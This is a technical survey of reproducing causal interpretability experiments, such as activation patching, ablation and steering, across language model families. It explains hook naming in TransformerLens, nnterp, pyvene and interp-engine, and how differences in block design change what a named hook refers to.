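# Reproducing causal interpretability experiments across language model families: software, configuration and shared intervention definitions

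## Causal experiments on language models and three ways to reproduce them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers look for the parts of a trained network that hold a piece of information or carry out a step of a calculation. Much of their evidence about language models comes from causal experiments, in which they run a model on some text, change some of the numbers inside it partway through, and measure the effect on the prediction.

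Observing a model without intervening on it can mislead researchers about which information the model uses. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, trained a simple classifier to read the gender of a name from the internal numbers of Pythia-6.9B, an openly released research model. The classifier reached 100% accuracy at almost every place they tried. When they intervened on those numbers and checked whether the model switched between "he" and "she", fewer places had an effect. The information was present in many places where the model did not use it for this task.

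Most causal experiments cover one or two models, so a finding about OpenAI's GPT-2 may not hold for other model families, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma. A model family is a group of models that share an architecture and a line of development. To test a finding in another family, a researcher has to repeat the experiment on a model whose code has different names for its parts and may compute them differently.

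### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. GPT-2 small splits "The capital of Spain is" into five tokens and represents each one with 768 numbers. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of blocks, twelve in GPT-2 small, and each block adds its output to it. This running sum is called the residual stream.

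A block has two working parts. The attention layer consists of several heads. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, and brings in a weighted mix of information from them. Attention is the only route by which information travels from one token position to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) handles each position separately, passing its vector through a wider layer with a non-linear function and back again. In GPT-2 a normalisation step rescales the vector before each part reads it, while the stream itself stays as it was. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, write the update for position $i$ at layer $l$ as

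$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

where $a$ is the output of the attention layer and $m$ the output of the MLP. After the last block the model multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The prediction of the next word comes from the last position, here " is".

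An activation is any intermediate tensor of numbers that the model computes, and researchers access activations through hooks. A hook is a function that the user attaches to a module of the network in PyTorch, the Python framework used for most of this research. PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* specifies that the function runs each time a module has computed its output and may return a new value that replaces that output. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes how this widely used interpretability library adds named hook points. These are modules that pass their input through unchanged, placed at fixed points in the model, such as `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` for the residual stream after block 5 (counting from zero). A hook function at a hook point can copy the tensor for later use, or return another tensor of the same shape for the model to use in its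 place.

### Swapping Spain for Italy

Wu (2024), in *Introduction to pyvene*, teaches interventions with the prompts "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of Italy is". The first is the base, the input whose run the researcher changes. The second is the source, which supplies the replacement. A plain version of the experiment needs three forward passes:

1. Run the model on the source and save the residual stream at " Italy" after block $\ell$.
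2. Run the model on the base, untouched, and record the probability of " Rome". (The leading space belongs to the token.)
3. Run the model on the base again, overwrite the vector at " Spain" after block $\ell$ with the saved one, let the remaining blocks compute as usual, and record the probability of " Rome" again.

In TransformerLens the two runs that involve the swap take a few lines:

```python
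name = "blocks.5.hook_resid_post"
_, cache = model.run_with_cache("The capital of Italy is")

def swap(resid, hook):
    resid[:, p, :] = cache[name][:, p, :]   # p: index of the country token
    return resid

logits = model.run_with_hooks("The capital of Spain is",
                              fwd_hooks=[(name, swap)])
prob = logits[0, -1].softmax(dim=-1)[rome]  # rome: vocabulary index of " Rome"
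```

This is an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, causal tracing or resample ablation, among other names (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). It is a special case of a hard intervention, which *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines as fixing a variable to a constant, overriding whatever would have determined it. Here the constant is the value from the source run. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the formal theory and extends it to swaps whose source run itself contains a swap, and to swaps made on a re-expressed activation, such as a rotated one.

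How informative the result is depends on $\ell$. Because the two prompts differ only in the country token, a swap before the first block in GPT-2 turns the base run into the source run, and the probability of " Rome" matches its value for the source prompt. A swap after the last block changes nothing, because no attention layer remains to carry the new vector from " Spain" to " is". Both outcomes follow from the architecture alone. Between these extremes, the result depends on what the model has learned, and the effect of the swap fades at the depth where the final position has already received information about the country. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports this pattern for another kind of sentence, in tests on models that include OLMo-2-13B, with the position at which a swap works moving from the subject token in early layers to the final token in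 late ones.

A failed swap at " Spain" in a late layer therefore does not show that the model ignores the country. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, which is that an unchanged output means the relevant information is elsewhere, while a shift towards the source's answer means the activation was sufficient to produce that answer in the context of the base prompt. It is easy to overstate this sufficiency, since the same vector may have no effect in another sentence.

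Another common operation is ablation, in which the researcher replaces the activation with an uninformative value to find out whether the model's behaviour depends on it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists zero, mean, random and resample variants, and warns against concluding much from a behaviour that breaks merely because the intervention put the model into a state that ordinary text never produces. For example, many kinds of damage, including zeroing the vector at " Spain", would probably lower the probability of " Madrid".

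The remaining operation adds a vector to the activation, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, to push the model in some direction. The effect depends heavily on the strength $\alpha$. In *MURANO*, a framework for building such experiments, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) added a vector associated with California to the activations of Gemma 2 2B Instruct while it generated text. At strength 420, two of four texts contained broken or repeated word fragments, and at 2000, all four collapsed into repetitions of "California" or "Sacramento".

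Different operations on the same components can also give results that seem to conflict. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with " Mary", and earlier work had traced this partly to three attention heads called name movers. Bayat Makou and colleagues swapped the output of one head at a time for its output on a corrupted prompt, and swapping the name movers lowered the model's preference for the right name more than swapping any other heads. Then they ablated the same three heads by setting them to their average output. The preference, measured as a difference between two logits, rose slightly from 3.484 to 3.520. The swap shows that these heads carry information about the right name, but the ablation doesn't support the claim that the model needs them.

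### The ingredients of a result

Someone who wants to obtain the Spain and Italy result again needs six things.

| Ingredient | In the example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model revision and numerics | GPT-2 small, one fixed version of the weights, 32-bit arithmetic | Two researchers run slightly different models under one name |
| Prompts | Both sentences, with exact spacing and any added start token | The country token moves to another index |
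| Component | Residual stream after block $\ell$ | The MLP output of the same block is a different quantity |
| Unit location | The country token, all 768 dimensions | The swap lands on " of" or " is" |
| Operation and replacement value | Overwrite with the vector from the source run | An ablation tests another claim |
| Metric | Probability of " Rome" at the last position | A logit difference between " Rome" and " Madrid" may rank the layers differently |

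The middle three rows and the replacement value together make up the intervention definition. The last row is equally important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) varied the metric and how the prompt was corrupted in several localisation tasks, and found that these choices could lead to different conclusions about which parts of a model matter. If a paper omits these choices, its description fits several experiments, whose results may disagree.

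*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) gives a full description of its activation swaps in Qwen3-4B, Gemma-4-E4B-it and SmolLM3-3B. The researchers scanned eight layers at three token positions on 128 calibration questions and fixed one layer for each of two positions. They then ran the swaps in both directions on 512 held-out questions from another dataset. As controls, they added random changes of equal size and replaced activations with themselves. Replacing an activation with itself should leave the output unchanged, so if the output changes, the code has a bug.

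### Repeating, reimplementing, transferring

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) found that what one discipline means by "reproducibility" another means by "replicability". A year later, the Association for Computing Machinery swapped its definitions of the two terms (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). Plainer verbs avoid this confusion. A researcher can repeat a run with the original code and model, reimplement the experiment in another library on the original model, or transfer it to a model of another family.

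According to *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023), the same implementation on the same data should give the same results, a new implementation almost the same results, and new data at least the same findings. These expectations concern methods and data, but in interpretability the model is itself the object of study. Changing the model is therefore closer to what the National Academies call generalising, which means finding consistent results in a context or population that differs from the original.

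Because a repeat uses the same model, a failure means that something in the record is missing or wrong, such as a library version or a data file that does not match its description. Dotsinski and colleagues had this problem when they reran a study of how models choose between a fact and a false statement in the prompt. Given "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", a model may continue with " Apple" or " Google". The original code was spread over several branches, and many scripts needed repair. According to the original paper, each model answered every underlying factual prompt correctly, but GPT-2 small ranked the right token first for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. After the team repaired the code and filtered the prompts again, the main findings held for GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. However, the claim that factual information is located at the subject of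 the sentence did not hold for Pythia in either the new results or the original ones.

A reimplementation keeps the weights and changes the software. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on the NeurIPS reproducibility programme, calls work "robust" if its results hold under this change. Wu and colleagues rebuilt a well-known experiment on GPT2-XL in about 20 lines of pyvene code. They added noise to the subject of a factual sentence, restored single activations to their clean values, and reproduced the original map of where restoring an activation recovers the answer.

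The reimplementations by Bayat Makou and colleagues had more mixed results. For an experiment that adds or subtracts a "truth" direction in LLaMA-2-13B, they measured effects of 0.88 and 0.98, where the original had 0.85 and 0.97. The accuracy of classifiers trained on the same model's activations differed by up to 10.53 percentage points. In GPT-2 small, they recovered the three name movers, but an effect that other heads should have on all three appeared in only two and was slightly reversed in the third. The original study used the same model, so a difference between models cannot explain this discrepancy. Either the two experiments differ in some detail, or the original finding depends on its prompts more than is apparent from its summary. The team did not test other samples or settings, so the cause is unknown. Failures of this kind can still be worth publishing as findings about the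 experiment.

Transfer is the only one of the three tasks in which a failure can reveal something new about a model, but it also has the most ways to fail for other reasons. It is motivated by the hypothesis that the same circuits appear in different models, which Nanda calls universality in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. Anyone testing this hypothesis must first decide what "the same" means. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that a head's index within its layer is arbitrary even between two training runs of one architecture on the same data. Two mechanisms could instead match in their function, their depth in the network, when they form during training, how they connect to other parts, or the geometry of their weights.

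In practice, a result can be reproduced in one of these senses but not another. Trott tracked heads that attend to the previous token across nine training runs at each of four Pythia sizes. The heads emerged at about the same time in all the runs, after roughly 1,000 steps, but their positions varied much more. A claim about "head 7 of layer 10" can therefore fail in a related model that has the same mechanism elsewhere.

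If the swap in the Spain and Italy experiment leaves the probability of " Rome" unchanged in a Llama model, researchers need to rule out several more ordinary explanations before concluding that Llama stores capitals differently. The model may not complete the source prompt with " Rome" at all. Its tokenizer may have shifted the index, the hook may be on a component with a similar name but different contents, or the chosen block may come after information about the country has already reached the final position. The easiest safeguard is to run the new code on the original model first. If the result doesn't appear there either, the problem is probably in the code.

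Dotsinski and colleagues worked in this order, testing GPT-2 small and Pythia before Llama 3.1 8B, so they had good reason to trust their software when they found much weaker specialisation among Llama's attention heads. But they could not tell whether Llama distributes the computation over more heads or their method for finding specialised heads works poorly on that model. A successful transfer needs the same scrutiny. In a Llama model that predicts both capitals correctly, a swap at the country token before the first block will raise the probability of " Rome" as it does in GPT-2, but this agreement is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

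## How libraries give one name to matching parts of different models

To swap the vector at " Spain" after block 5, a script first has to find block 5. Most researchers get open models from Hugging Face, a company that hosts model weights and publishes Transformers, a Python library with separate code for each architecture. The library keeps the blocks at `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.layers` in Llama, so a script written for GPT-2 stops with an error on Llama before it changes any activations.

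Blocks also differ in what they return, which is more dangerous because the resulting errors are harder to notice. Some return a tensor holding the residual stream, and others return a tuple whose first element is that tensor. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, reports that Llama and Qwen blocks changed from tuples to tensors with version 4.54 of Transformers, and that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. For example, if a block returns a tuple, `output[0][:, p]` selects the vector at position `p` for every prompt in the batch. If it returns a tensor, `output[0]` is the first prompt alone, so the same expression selects dimension `p` at each of that prompt's positions. Python usually raises no error, and the swap overwrites the wrong numbers.

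### One block under five sets of names

The parts of block `i` have these names in Hugging Face's code for the two models and in three interpretability libraries. A dash means the library has no standard name for the part.

| Part | GPT-2 | Llama | TransformerLens 3 | nnterp | pyvene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole block | `transformer.h.i` | `model.layers.i` | `blocks.i` | `layers[i]` | `block_input`, `block_output` |
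| Normalisation before attention | `ln_1` | `input_layernorm` | `ln1` | – | – |
| Attention layer | `attn` | `self_attn` | `attn` | `self_attn` | `attention_input`, `attention_output` |
| Query, key and value projections | `c_attn` (one matrix) | `q_proj`, `k_proj`, `v_proj` | `attn.q`, `attn.k`, `attn.v` | – | `query_output`, `key_output`, `value_output` |
| Normalisation before the MLP | `ln_2` | `post_attention_layernorm` | `ln2` | – | – |
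| MLP | `mlp` | `mlp` | `mlp` | `mlp` | `mlp_input`, `mlp_output` |

Most of these names refer to modules, which are pieces of code with an input and an output, so a researcher also has to specify which of the two to change. pyvene includes that choice in the name, TransformerLens adds `hook_in` or `hook_out`, and nnterp has separate accessors for inputs and outputs. For example, the residual stream after block 5 is `blocks.5.hook_out` in TransformerLens, `layers_output[5]` in nnterp, and `block_output` at layer 5 in pyvene. The name `blocks.5.hook_resid_post`, from the Spain and Italy example, still works in TransformerLens 3 as an alias. Two models can still compute different quantities at places with the same name.

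### Reimplementing every model

TransformerLens originally solved the naming problem with a transformer of its own, called `HookedTransformer`. Loading GPT-2 this way has four steps:

1. The library downloads GPT-2's weights and settings from Hugging Face.
2. It translates the settings into its own vocabulary, such as `d_model` for the width of the residual stream and `n_heads` for the number of attention heads.
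3. It rearranges the weights into a standard layout. The query weights of one layer, for example, become a tensor with one matrix per head.
4. It puts the weights into its own transformer code, with the options that GPT-2 needs, and this code does all the computing from then on.

Llama goes through the same steps and ends up in the same code, so a script that works on one model needs few changes for the other. The developers could also put a hook point at any step of the calculation, including those inside the attention layer, because they wrote all of the code themselves.

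This approach required somebody to rewrite each new architecture's calculation inside TransformerLens. Manifund's *transformerlens bridge funding*, a proposal to pay for a replacement, describes the many reimplementations and checks that this took. Any small mistake in rewriting Llama, for example, produces a model that has Llama's weights but differs slightly from Llama. If an experiment fails on a new family, the library's copy of the model could therefore be at fault, even when the researcher's own code is right.

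In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026), who became the library's main maintainer in February 2026, gives these two problems as the reasons for changing the design. Larson writes that adding models had been the biggest difficulty in versions 1 and 2, that support for new models lagged behind the field, and that every departure from Hugging Face's version could cause bugs. Version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, introduced the loader `TransformerBridge`, which keeps Hugging Face's code and adds hook points around it. `HookedTransformer` still works in the 3.x releases but will be removed in the next major version, according to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*.

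### Wrapping the original code

When an interpretability library wraps a model, Transformers builds the model from its own code and loads the published weights. The interpretability library then looks up the architecture in a table of names and links each standard name to a module. During a forward pass, the original code runs as usual, with the library's hooks attached to the modules the researcher chose.

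NNsight does this without the table of names. It can open any architecture that Transformers provides, but researchers have to use Hugging Face's own module names. They write their interventions inside a block of Python code called a trace, which NNsight carries out while the model runs. Dumas built nnterp on top of NNsight to add the missing standard names. With nnterp, the swap looks like this:

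```python
from nnterp import StandardizedTransformer
model = StandardizedTransformer("openai-community/gpt2")

with model.trace("The capital of Italy is"):
    italy = model.layers_output[5][:, p, :].save()

with model.trace("The capital of Spain is"):
    resid = model.layers_output[5].clone()
    resid[:, p, :] = italy              # p: index of the country token
    model.layers_output[5] = resid
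    probs = model.next_token_probs.save()
```

For a Llama model, the researcher changes the name in the second line and checks `p` again, since Llama's tokenizer adds a start token. The lines that do the swap stay the same. Inside a trace, the code must access activations in the order the model computes them, so a line that accesses layer 10 cannot come before one that accesses layer 5.

A wrapper works best where the original code has a module boundary, but some interesting quantities, mainly attention weights, are not at one. In Hugging Face's code, attention weights are a temporary variable inside a function, and the fastest implementations of attention never store them in full. To reach them, nnterp switches the model to a slower implementation called eager attention and uses an NNsight feature that reads intermediate variables. Dumas warns that this may break when Hugging Face renames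 a variable. TransformerLens has the same constraint, and its adapter for the Apertus model also forces eager attention, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package*. The eager and faster implementations should agree except for rounding, but they are different code.

Wrapping also makes experiments depend on Hugging Face's releases. The change from tuples to tensors in version 4.54 could not have affected a `HookedTransformer`, which used TransformerLens' own forward pass. Wrapping is still worthwhile for researchers who want to study many families, because they can check a wrapper directly against the code it wraps, and one update to the wrapper repairs every experiment that uses it.

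### A TransformerBridge adapter for Llama

`TransformerBridge` needs one adapter for each architecture. The adapter is a Python class, and TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* divides it into configuration attributes, a component mapping and rules for reshaping weights.

The configuration attributes record how the architecture calculates. Three of them separate Llama from GPT-2:

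| Attribute | Llama | GPT-2 | Difference in the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `normalization_type` | `"RMS"` | `"LN"` | GPT-2 subtracts the mean from a vector before rescaling it, and Llama only rescales |
| `positional_embedding_type` | `"rotary"` | `"standard"` | Llama rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, and GPT-2 adds a position vector to the token vector at the start |
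| `gated_mlp` | `True` | `False` | Llama's MLP multiplies two projections of its input together, and GPT-2's has only one |

Sizes such as the number of layers come from Hugging Face's configuration file, where field names also vary between models. For instance, the maximum length of a text may be called `n_positions` or `max_position_embeddings`, and the bridge translates both to `n_ctx`.

The component mapping links each standard name to a Hugging Face module and to a class that adds the hook points. The entries for the attention layer begin as follows:

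```python
# Llama: three separate projections
"attn": PositionEmbeddingsAttentionBridge(name="self_attn",
    submodules={"q": LinearBridge(name="q_proj"), ...})

# GPT-2: one projection for all three
"attn": JointQKVAttentionBridge(name="attn",
    submodules={"qkv": LinearBridge(name="c_attn"), ...})
```

The mapping is nested, so the two modules called `c_proj` in every GPT-2 block can have different names. The adapter maps the attention layer's output projection to `attn.o` and the MLP's output projection to `mlp.out`.

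The reshaping rules give the weights the layout that TransformerLens' analysis functions require. Hugging Face stores Llama's query projection as a flat matrix, with the rows for head 0 first, then those for head 1, and so on. The adapter applies the rule `(n h) m -> n m h`, where `n` is the number of heads, `h` the width of a head and `m` the width of the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, this turns a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 into 32 matrices of 4,096 × 128, one for each query head. The model has only eight key heads, each shared by four query heads, so the same rule turns its key projection into eight matrices. The adapter must pass on the number of key heads separately, because splitting the key matrix into 32 heads would cut it in the wrong places.

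When a user loads a model, the bridge reads the architecture's name from the configuration file, picks the adapter registered under that name, and attaches the hook points. Many architectures need only small changes to an existing adapter. Mistral, OLMo and Granite follow Llama's pattern, and the adapter for Qwen2 differs from Llama's mainly in the class it uses for the MLP. Renaming can't handle differences in arithmetic. Gemma, for example, multiplies its token vectors by the square root of the residual stream's width, so its adapter needs an extra step. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide* therefore asks contributors to start from the closest existing adapter and list every way the new architecture differs from it.

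### Splitting GPT-2's fused matrix

At every position, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value. Its attention weights come from comparing queries with keys, and the values are what it mixes. Llama has a separate matrix for each of the three. GPT-2 multiplies by one large matrix and cuts the result into pieces:

$$x W + b = [\,q \;\; k \;\; v\,], \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{768 \times 2304}$$

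Here $x$ is the normalised vector at one position in GPT-2 small. The first 768 numbers of the result are the queries of all twelve heads, the next 768 are the keys, and the last 768 are the values. Each head has 64 numbers in each part. Counting from zero, the query of head 7 occupies numbers 448 to 511, its key 1,216 to 1,279, and its value 1,984 to 2,047.

Without a library, a researcher who wants to replace the key of head 7 has to work out these indices and overwrite only that slice of the output of `c_attn`. The bridge splits the output into separate parts. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, the full output is at `attn.qkv.hook_out`, with 2,304 numbers per position here, and `attn.k.hook_out` holds only the keys, arranged by head. The bridge also uses the name `attn.k.hook_out` for Llama, so an experiment on keys can use the same line of code for both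 models.

Fused matrices have to be split differently in different models, so the adapter has to supply the rule for splitting them. The output of Pythia's fused layer, `query_key_value`, contains the query, key and value of head 0, then those of head 1, and so on. Code written for GPT-2 that changes numbers 448 to 511 as the query of head 7 would therefore change the wrong values in Pythia, without any warning. To handle these differences, the class for fused layers accepts a splitting function, `split_qkv_matrix`, as an argument, as TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.joint_qkv_attention module* documents. Baichuan, a Chinese model family, has another fused layer, `W_pack`.

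After the split, the bridge, rather than Hugging Face's code, turns attention scores into attention weights and applies them, so that researchers can intervene on the weights at `attn.hook_pattern`. The new design reimplements much less of the model than the old one did, but it still reimplements part of attention, where many circuit experiments take place.

### Renaming in nnterp and pyvene

nnterp's map is much smaller than an adapter. It is mainly a dictionary of old and new names, which NNsight applies when it loads the model. For GPT-2, `h` becomes `layers`, `attn` becomes `self_attn`, and `transformer.ln_f`, the normalisation after the last block, becomes `ln_final`. Llama needs hardly any renaming, because nnterp modelled its scheme on Llama's names. The original names keep working alongside the new ones, so a researcher can still use a component that nnterp has not standardised.

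The dictionary alone does not prevent the tuple problem, because a module called `layers[5]` can still return either a tuple or a tensor. nnterp therefore has accessors such as `layers_output[5]`, which always read and write the tensor itself. nnterp's *Documentation* lists accessors for the inputs and outputs of blocks, attention layers and MLPs. If nnterp has no translation for a model's module names, users can supply their own in a `RenameConfig` object.

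pyvene leaves the model's names alone and translates the researcher's request. The user describes an intervention as data, for example `{"layer": 5, "component": "block_output"}`, and pyvene looks up `block_output` in a table called `type_to_module_mapping`. The table has a separate set of entries for each model class. For GPT-2 the entry leads to the output of `transformer.h[5]`, and for Llama to the output of `model.layers[5]`. pyvene describes each of its model files as a mapping of this kind, and adds a second table that derives the size of each activation from the model's configuration. pyvene needs the sizes because some interventions have trainable parts, such as a rotation of the activation, whose dimensions must match the model.

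The choice between nnterp and pyvene depends mostly on the experiment. An nnterp script is ordinary Python, which is convenient when the replacement value comes from a complicated calculation. pyvene separates the description of an intervention from the code that runs it, so researchers can save and share the description. pyvene also has names for queries, keys and values, whereas the page for nnterp 1.3.0 still lists access to them as a desirable addition. To repeat the swap of single name-mover heads in GPT-2, an nnterp user would have to work with NNsight directly instead of using nnterp's standard names, and would then need different code for each model family.

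*auto matching hidden layers in pytorch llms* proposes guessing the names from PyTorch's list of modules instead of using a written table. In GPT-2 small, twelve entries follow the pattern `transformer.h.{num}`, so these must be the blocks, and each contains an entry ending in `attn`. This is quick for a model that no library covers yet, but it relies on developers choosing sensible names and doesn't establish what the modules compute.

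### Supported and verified models

Larson reports that TransformerLens supported about two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out, and that version 3.0 supports 48 architectures and 9,000 models. TransformerLens's current project description lists more than 50 architecture families. Each adapter covers every model with the same architecture, so the number of supported models grows much faster than the number of adapters. A later adapter for the MarianMT translation models added 154 models, according to a copy of the project's change history on GitCode.

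TransformerLens' *HuggingFace Model Scraper* describes the program that compiles the list of supported models. The program goes through the models on Hugging Face, reads the architecture's name from each configuration file, and adds the model, without running it, if an adapter exists under exactly that name. By default it ignores models with fewer than 500 downloads, unless they come from an organisation known for that architecture, and it leaves out quantised models, whose weights have reduced precision.

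A separate program verifies a model by loading it and comparing its outputs with Hugging Face's. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.schemas module* defines four states for an entry: unverified, verified, skipped and failed. New entries start as unverified. The list of supported models can therefore include models that failed verification, or that were never tested because they were too large for the available memory. The program starts with the most downloaded models of each architecture (TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.verify_models module*), so rarely used models are likely to be checked last.

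For most of the 9,000 models, the risk is smaller than the word "unverified" suggests. A retrained version of Llama runs through the same adapter as Llama, so a test of one is good evidence about the other. The evidence is weaker when two models share an architecture's name but have different settings. For example, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are both registered as `LlamaForCausalLM`, but Llama 2 7B has as many key heads as query heads, while Llama 3.1 8B has one key head for every four query heads. An adapter tested only on Llama 2 7B could still mishandle the keys of Llama 3.1 8B.

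TransformerLens's main verification program assumes that a model consists of transformer blocks, so it doesn't cover some architectures. Mamba models, for example, have no attention layers and instead carry information through the text in a running state. TransformerLens has adapters for two versions of Mamba and tests them separately. The standard names are of limited use for these models, since they have no `attn.q` for an experiment to change.

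Before they start, researchers can call `check_model_support`, which reports separately whether a model is supported and whether it has been verified. `list_supported_models` can list only verified models. Both functions are in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.sources.transformers module*, which also shows how the loader has changed since April. Version 3.0 had dropped the options for splitting a model across several GPUs and for setting the maximum text length, but both have returned. A `revision` option now lets the user specify an exact version of the weights. The package tracker depscope lists version 3.1.0.

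nnterp's coverage is harder to state, because the paper by Dumas contains several figures. The abstract and introduction give 16 architecture families and more than 50 model variants, and a later section gives 21 families. The appendix lists 26 model classes by name as tested and working, with access to attention weights still incomplete for four of them. The list of 26 is the most useful figure, since a reader can check whether a particular class is on it. It can't be compared directly with TransformerLens' 48 architectures, however. nnterp standardises far fewer components per model, so each new class takes less work to add.

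### Standard names on a faster engine

Hugging Face's code is easy to read and modify but slow for large models. Companies that serve models to many users often run them with vLLM, an open-source program built for speed. On 31 August 2026, Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, released interp-engine, which uses vLLM by default and adds standard hook points to it.

In *Introducing*, the announcement of the interp-engine library, Lin (2026) counts 34 standard points across all supported architectures, from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. According to Lin, vLLM alone gives access only to the residual stream. Some of the 34 points are for models that carry several residual streams in parallel, where a name like `hook_resid_post` no longer refers to a single vector per position. A visual guide shows where each point is in a model and how interp-engine derives it, and users can view two architectures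 side by side, such as Gemma 2 and Gemma 3.

The main attraction of interp-engine is its speed. In Lin's demonstration with DeepSeek V4 Flash, it completed an analysis about seven times faster than Transformers and produced the same outputs. Lin also claims more than 40 times the throughput of Transformers for large models of this kind. Both figures are the developer's own measurements. If they hold up, the speed would be especially useful for transfer experiments, because testing a swap at every layer and several positions on hundreds of prompts takes many thousands of forward passes for each model.

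With this engine, however, the code under the wrapper is vLLM's own rather than Hugging Face's. vLLM's implementations of the common architectures are written to run fast, and its version of Llama fuses the query, key and value projections into one matrix, as GPT-2 does. As with `HookedTransformer`, then, the code that runs may not be a faithful copy of the published model. Lin reports comparing more than 50 models with Transformers and with other interpretability libraries, and finding incorrect outputs in some of those libraries. The comparison scripts are in interp-engine's repository, so a researcher can run them on a model before relying on interp-engine's 34 names.

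## Where the same name refers to different quantities

A hook on the input of `post_attention_layernorm` runs without error in Llama, Pythia and OLMo 2, and in each model it returns one vector per token, as wide as the residual stream. In Llama, these vectors are the residual stream after the attention layer has added its output. In Pythia, they are the residual stream before attention, and in OLMo 2 they are the attention layer's output alone. A script that uses this hook to swap the vector at the token " Spain" would therefore run a different experiment on each model.

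This name comes from Hugging Face, but an interpretability library's standard names can also refer to different quantities in different models, because a module's inputs and outputs depend on how the architecture arranges the modules within a block.

### Block equations

In the equations below, $x$ is the residual stream entering a block at one token position, $y$ is the stream leaving it, and $N_1$ and $N_2$ are normalisation steps. Attn also uses the vectors at earlier positions, which the notation leaves out.

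GPT-2 and Llama run attention and the MLP in sequence and normalise the input of each. Modular's *Transformer block*, a tutorial on building GPT-2, gives the pattern as `x = x + sublayer(layer_norm(x))`. Applied to both layers, this sequential pre-norm design is

$$a = \mathrm{Attn}(N_1(x)), \quad r = x + a, \quad m = \mathrm{MLP}(N_2(r)), \quad y = r + m$$

In BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words, the normalisation comes after each layer, as TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.components* describes. BERT normalises the sum, so each block rescales the residual stream itself:

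$$a = \mathrm{Attn}(x), \quad r = N_1(x + a), \quad m = \mathrm{MLP}(r), \quad y = N_2(r + m)$$

TransformerLens also classes OLMo 2 as post-norm. However, OLMo 2 normalises only what each layer is about to add, and leaves the stream alone:

$$a = \mathrm{Attn}(x), \quad r = x + N_1(a), \quad m = \mathrm{MLP}(r), \quad y = r + N_2(m)$$

Pythia has a parallel design, in which attention and the MLP both start from $x$. Penzai's *build_gpt_neox_block*, part of a Google DeepMind library for building and inspecting networks, gives the equation for GPT-NeoX, the architecture behind Pythia. Written in the same form, it is

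$$a = \mathrm{Attn}(N_1(x)), \quad m = \mathrm{MLP}(N_2(x)), \quad y = x + a + m$$

Three common descriptions of a component have these meanings in the four designs:

| Design | Attention output, as the block adds it | Residual after attention | Input of the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential pre-norm (GPT-2, Llama) | $a$ | $x + a$ | $N_2(x + a)$ |
| Post-norm (BERT) | $a$ | $N_1(x + a)$ | $N_1(x + a)$ |
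| Post-norm (OLMo 2) | $N_1(a)$ | $x + N_1(a)$ | $x + N_1(a)$ |
| Parallel (Pythia) | $a$ | none | $N_2(x)$ |

In OLMo 2, setting either $a$ or $N_1(a)$ to zero removes the attention layer's contribution, but doubling them has different effects. Doubling $N_1(a)$ doubles the contribution, whereas the normalisation almost completely undoes a doubling of $a$. Gemma 2 has the same ambiguity, because it normalises both before and after each layer. TransformerLens lets an adapter choose which value `hook_attn_out` refers to. The example in the `transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block` module redirects it to `ln1_post.hook_out`, the value after the extra normalisation.

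### Attention and the MLP in parallel

A parallel block has no residual state between attention and the MLP. The sum of the block input $x$ and the attention output $a$ can be computed, but no part of the model uses it. TransformerLens therefore omits `hook_resid_mid`, its name for the residual after attention, in GPT-J, Pythia, Phi, Cohere, CodeGen and some Falcon models. This is useful because in Pythia the input to the normalisation before the MLP is $x$, so a library that applied Llama's mapping would label the residual from before attention as the residual after it.

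Even a component that exists in both designs can have different effects. Suppose an experiment changes the attention output by $\delta$ at one position. In GPT-2 the block's output changes by

$$\Delta y = \delta + \mathrm{MLP}(N_2(r + \delta)) - \mathrm{MLP}(N_2(r))$$

and in Pythia by $\Delta y = \delta$. In GPT-2, the MLP of the same block responds to the change, while in Pythia the first MLP that can respond is in the next block. If swapping an attention output has a weaker effect in Pythia, this may be part of the reason. A researcher who wants to compare the attention layers alone can hold $m$ at its value from the base run in GPT-2, so that both blocks pass on exactly $\delta$.

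### Attention inputs in OLMo 2 and DeepSeek

"Attention input" can mean the residual stream $x$ or the normalised vector $N_1(x)$ that the attention module receives. TransformerLens' older names use the stream. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, `hook_attn_in`, `hook_mlp_in`, `hook_q_input`, `hook_k_input` and `hook_v_input` all refer to the residual stream before normalisation. The last three let an experiment change the stream separately for queries, keys and values. The same page lists two exceptions to the older names' use of the stream.

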